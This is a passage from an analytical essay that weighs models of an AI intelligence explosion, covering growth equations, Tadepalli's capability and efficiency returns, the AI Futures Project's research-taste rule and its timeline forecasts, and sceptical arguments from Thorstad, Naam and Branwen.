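Even this experiment would cover only the design of harnesses. To test the design of models, researchers could let each improver choose the data and training method for a new model, with a fixed amount of computing power. They could keep this affordable by training small models, which they could score on a wide range of tasks. But a small model is too weak to design its own successor, so an experiment with several generations would have to train models close to the best available, which only a few companies can afford to do even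 once.

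## What forecasts of AI progress assume about the link

No company has published an experiment of that kind, so forecasters have to assume how much AI systems will improve at AI research as they become more capable. This assumption is usually part of an equation for how fast AI improves, and forecasters put it in different places.

### The exponent in the growth equation

Many recent models rely on one simple equation, which the philosopher Toby Ord examined in August 2026 in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*:

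$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

Here *A* is some measure of AI capability, *k* is a constant, and the left-hand side is the speed at which *A* rises. The exponent *r* determines how much that speed depends on *A* itself. If *r* is 0, AI improves at a constant speed. If *r* is negative, progress slows as AI gets better. If *r* is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time.

For other values of *r*, each doubling takes 2 to the power of 1 − *r* times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. If *r* is 0.5, the next two take about 1.4 and 2 years, so *A* rises faster and faster but falls further and further behind an exponential. If *r* is 1.5, they take about 8.5 and 6 months, and infinitely many doublings would fit into 3.4 years. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects this to literally happen. The equation would stop applying before then.

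If *A* is intelligence, the equation links intelligence to design, because *A* is the designers' intelligence on the right-hand side and the intelligence of what they design on the left. If extra intelligence did not help with design, and improvements did not get harder to find, *r* would be 0. But *r* also falls when improvements get harder to find. An *r* of 0.5 could mean that smarter designers are much better at design but face much harder problems, or that they are only slightly better and the problems are no harder.

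Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, keeps these apart with a ratio:

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

The link is *a*, the amount by which a small rise in capability increases research productivity. The share of this gain that survives testing, training and deployment is χ, and the amount by which the same rise makes further progress harder is σ. The effect of an improvement grows over successive rounds if *a*χ/σ is above 1. If an improvement would make research 6 percent more productive, but only half of that gain reaches the next system and further progress gets 4 percent harder, the ratio is 0.75 and the effect fades.

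In Burtsev's basic model, more staff or more computing power speeds up progress without changing the ratio. Fast progress alone therefore does not show that an explosion has begun, and no particular level of intelligence triggers one.

AI also improves in rounds, and the equation ignores how long they take. Ord proves that capability can become infinite at a definite date only if the length of each round approaches zero fast enough, however large the gain per round. In the earlier example, 49 generations that each gain 10 percent make a system more than 100 times as intelligent. This takes 49 years if each generation takes a year, but just under 10 years if the first takes a year and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

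Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds can become arbitrarily short, since training a model or designing a chip will always take some time. A minimum length rules out infinite capability but may make little practical difference. If no generation in the example could take less than a month, the 49 generations would take about 11 years.

### More researchers or better ones

Several of these models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for the growth of technology:

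$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

*L* is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. A positive β means ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

Modellers who apply this to AI often let *A* stand for efficiency, the amount of research work that AI does with a given amount of computing power *C*. The labour supply is then *L* = *CA*, since an AI system that needs half as much computing power can run as twice as many copies. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

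$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

If computing power stays fixed, this reduces to the first equation, with *r* equal to 1 + λ − β. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4, *r* is 1.1 and growth is explosive, even though no researcher has become more intelligent.

These models assume an AI system that does research as well as a person, then calculate what happens as its copies multiply. Ord calls this an "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion" and points out that the models leave out an explosion of intelligence itself. He suggests that they give something like a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. Like the earlier argument from research output, the models do not need the proportionality thesis.

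Forecasts that only count copies would be a lower bound on progress only if greater numbers can make up for lower quality. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If no number of students would be enough, these forecasts can overestimate progress.

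### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli divides AI research into tasks and holds the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power fixed. Capability is the share of the tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a unit of computing power does on those tasks. The tasks complement one another, so doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another.

An explosion, meaning progress that keeps accelerating, needs both capability and efficiency to rise fast enough. If only efficiency rises, the tasks left to people limit total research effort. Suppose AI can do 90 percent of the tasks and has unlimited computing power. Total research effort can then be at most ten times what people could manage alone if no task can substitute for another, or at most about 370 times under Tadepalli's main assumption about substitution. If only capability rises, AI spreads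 the same computing power over more tasks, and the supply of AI labour does not grow.

Both conditions take the form of a return that has to exceed 1. The efficiency return is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while research staff at leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the two growth rates, in logarithms, is

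$$\frac{\ln 2.5}{\ln 2.4} \approx \frac{0.92}{0.86} = 1.07$$

with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

The capability return is the number of times the ceiling set by human-only tasks doubles. Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates the return from the time horizons published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The longest horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to better software. Judging by the lengths of METR's tasks, each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. This gives a return of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

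Both estimates are above 1, but the intervals are wide. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence, and both conditions held in 49 percent of them. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of simulations, which is more informative than the 49 percent figure.

Capability in this model depends on which AI research tasks AI can do, so it differs from intelligence. A system could become far better at physics and law without gaining capability if it did not take over any more AI research tasks. Developers could also raise capability by training a model on AI research tasks alone. Once AI can do a task, Tadepalli counts doing it better as a gain in efficiency, so a system that chose experiments far better than any person would have the same capability as one that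 chose them adequately. As Tadepalli acknowledges, this leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research taste, which is the kind that the proportionality thesis would most directly explain.

The model still assumes a weaker link, between METR's tasks and the everyday work of AI research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Ramez Naam, 2026) gives evidence against that link. At a success rate of 80 percent, time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

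A constant gap would not affect Tadepalli's calculation, which uses only the growth rate. But Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. With the other inputs unchanged, the capability return stays above 1 as long as the horizon on real research doubles in about 450 days or less.

### How the AI Futures Project gets from capability to taste

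The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) does include research taste. It forecasts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will be much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its measure of general progress is effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of training methods. In the model, as effective compute rises, AI gets better at coding and develops better research taste, and both speed up research.

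The group has some data for the coding part. It originally used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute full automation would require. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which time horizon, if any, corresponds to full automation. They prefer to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

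The model assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher. That percentile is 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5. The model also assumes that every tenfold increase in effective compute raises an AI's taste by the same number of standard deviations, even beyond the human range. An AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would have about 45 times the median taste. No person has ever been that far above the median, so we can't use evidence about people to check whether the rule holds there.

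This rule is the model's link between intelligence and design, and its slope matters a great deal. If a tenfold increase in effective compute adds one standard deviation, doubling an AI's taste takes about 44 times as much effective compute. If the increase adds only half a standard deviation, doubling taste takes about 1,900 times as much.

In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecasts forward sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* because of new evidence. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not be surprising, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. The update converts this into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given a speedup that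 large by November a probability below 4 percent.

They then estimated when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, which roughly means when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

| What the method uses | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
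| Speedup of software research per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research | Late 2027 |
| Staff's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The last three methods do not use the taste rule but still give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The forecast that superhuman AI researchers will arrive soon therefore depends only partly on the rule. It depends more on whether the speedup at Anthropic is real, is due to AI and will continue to grow.

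The group has not measured taste directly for this forecast. It estimates taste by keeping the runs of its forecasting model that match the observed speedup. In the median one of these runs, AI already had the taste of a median researcher in September. Direct tests give mixed results. The best AI model beat the human experts on TasteVal, but Anthropic found that even the best model did worse than researchers on TASTE. If the speedup has another cause, the group's estimate of taste is too high. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli suggests that more computing power for experiments probably explains part of the speedup.

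Taste matters more for what happens after AI research is automated. Lifland and colleagues put the chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Tadepalli objects that METR's report concerns only the automation of AI research, while Lifland and colleagues' model treats the step from there to general superintelligence as another research milestone. People who expect slower progress often argue that AI companies will lack data on work outside AI research. Chalmers had raised the same issue when he asked whether a capacity that amplifies itself would bring the other capacities people care about. METR's report does not help answer that question, so it is a weaker reason to expect superintelligence in 2027 than to expect superhuman AI researchers.

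### Five reasons to expect slower growth

Even if smarter systems are always better designers, each improvement may be smaller than the last, as in the earlier series of 10, 5 and 2.5 percent. Thorstad gives five reasons to expect this or to doubt that growth will stay fast.

One argument against forecasts of sustained exponential or faster growth is that they are extraordinary claims that need extraordinary evidence. Fast growth often levels off. For example, a 1960 model projected that the world's population would reach infinity by 2026, but a 2019 United Nations projection has it levelling off at around 11 billion.

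Thorstad also expects bottlenecks, because a process that cannot be sped up eventually limits all the others. Physical limits are another reason, since the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom. New chip factories also cost billions of dollars.

Another reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. This is a fair objection to treating the two as proportional, but it doesn't show how intelligence affects the ability to design.

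The remaining reason, that good ideas become harder to find, has the most evidence. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that the productivity of research on computer chips fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving at the same pace only because companies put far more people and money into the work.

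AI researchers may cope better than humans with one cause of the decline, the growing amount that researchers have to learn. But Thorstad argues that the decline is mostly due to the remaining ideas being harder to find, which would also affect AI researchers. That seems right, but it does not settle whether progress would slow down. If chips doubled in capacity every two years, the 43 years contained about 21 doublings, and each took roughly 14 percent more research than the one before. If every doubling had also made the researchers more than 14 percent more productive, progress would have accelerated despite the falling yield. Human researchers did not improve that fast, but AI researchers might, since doubling chip capacity can allow twice as many of them to run.

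Whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI researchers improve is therefore an empirical question. The efficiency return already accounts for the rising difficulty. Tadepalli lists earlier central estimates of this return of 0.83 for chess programs, 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. These fall on both sides of 1, which is a good reason to reject confident forecasts in either direction.

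The link could also exist but be too weak to matter. The Princeton CITP blog post comparing machine design to chess considers the case where the speed of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence. A machine with an intelligence of 10,000 would then improve its successors only twice as fast as one with an intelligence of 100. Smarter machines would always be better designers, but intelligence would grow only slightly faster than linearly.

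### Naam's square law

In an older argument, Naam assumes that the difficulty of designing an AI grows with the square of its intelligence. Naam wrote that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a new AI only 70 percent as intelligent as itself. In a follow-up, Naam used a reader's spreadsheet that defines intelligence as the ability to do AI research. This definition treats intelligence and design capacity as the same thing, so the argument is only about diminishing returns.

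The 70 percent figure does not follow from the assumptions. Suppose a team with an intelligence of 1 can build an AI with an intelligence of 2, which counts as 4 units of difficulty. An AI at 2 can do twice the work, or 8 units, and the square root of 8 is about 2.83. The successor is 41 percent more intelligent than its designer. What falls to 70 percent is the improvement factor, from 2 to 1.41. Continuing in the same way gives

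$$1,\; 2,\; 2.83,\; 3.36,\; 3.67,\; \dots \;\to\; 4$$

so intelligence never exceeds four times the team's level. Naam is right that there would be no runaway growth on these assumptions, but the machines would not get worse.

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the writer Gwern Branwen replies to Naam that an AI could always match itself by making a copy, which rules out the 70 percent result. Branwen also rejects the assumption that the AI's computing power is fixed, since the AI could obtain more. In the example, each doubling of intelligence takes twice as much computing power as the one before, so going from 64 to 128 times the team's level takes 64 times as much as the first doubling. AI companies have increased their computing power by more than that. The growth would then depend on how fast people or machines can build more hardware.

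Branwen's other main reply is that AI can transform the world even if it doesn't keep improving forever, because its improvement could stop well above the human level. Small advantages also add up. A chess program rated 476 points above the best human player should win about 94 percent of single games, but 99.8 percent of five-game matches. This is a good argument that a modest lead in intelligence could matter a great deal. But Branwen concedes that returns may shrink, so the argument does not support the claim that gains are proportionate.

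Chalmers has to assume more about the link than Branwen does. His argument still holds if returns shrink late enough, but a limit at four times the team's level would be far short of superintelligence if that means 100 times human intelligence. Thorstad objects that Chalmers mostly restates his thesis when he expects a 10 percent gain to lead to a larger one. Chalmers and Naam disagree about how fast the difficulty rises, and Chalmers gives no estimate of it.

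### If the link were weak

A weak link between intelligence and design capacity would affect models of an efficiency explosion the least. These models require AI systems that can do research as well as people, and developers could produce such systems by training them for research directly. After that, the models require only more copies of these systems. A weak link would still remove the extra growth that Ord expects from rising intelligence, and leave it uncertain whether many ordinary researchers can do the work of a few outstanding ones.

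Tadepalli's result would also hold if the link were moderately weak. If progress on METR's tasks carried over to AI research only half as well as assumed, the capability return would fall from 3.45 to about 1.7, which still meets the condition. The efficiency condition is much closer to failing, and it depends mainly on how quickly AI gets cheaper to run. But if the link were so weak that the capability return fell below 1, no gain in efficiency could produce an explosion in the model.

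The doubts of Thorstad and Naam would become stronger, since both expect growth to slow even if more intelligent systems are better designers.

If general capability added little to research taste, the AI Futures Project's forecast would weaken most for the period after superhuman AI researchers arrive. AI could still take over the coding and run more experiments, but its choice of experiments would improve slowly and computing power would limit progress. The extrapolations for 2027 and 2028 could still prove correct, because they start from a speedup METR has already estimated, but there would be much less reason to expect superintelligence within months of those dates.
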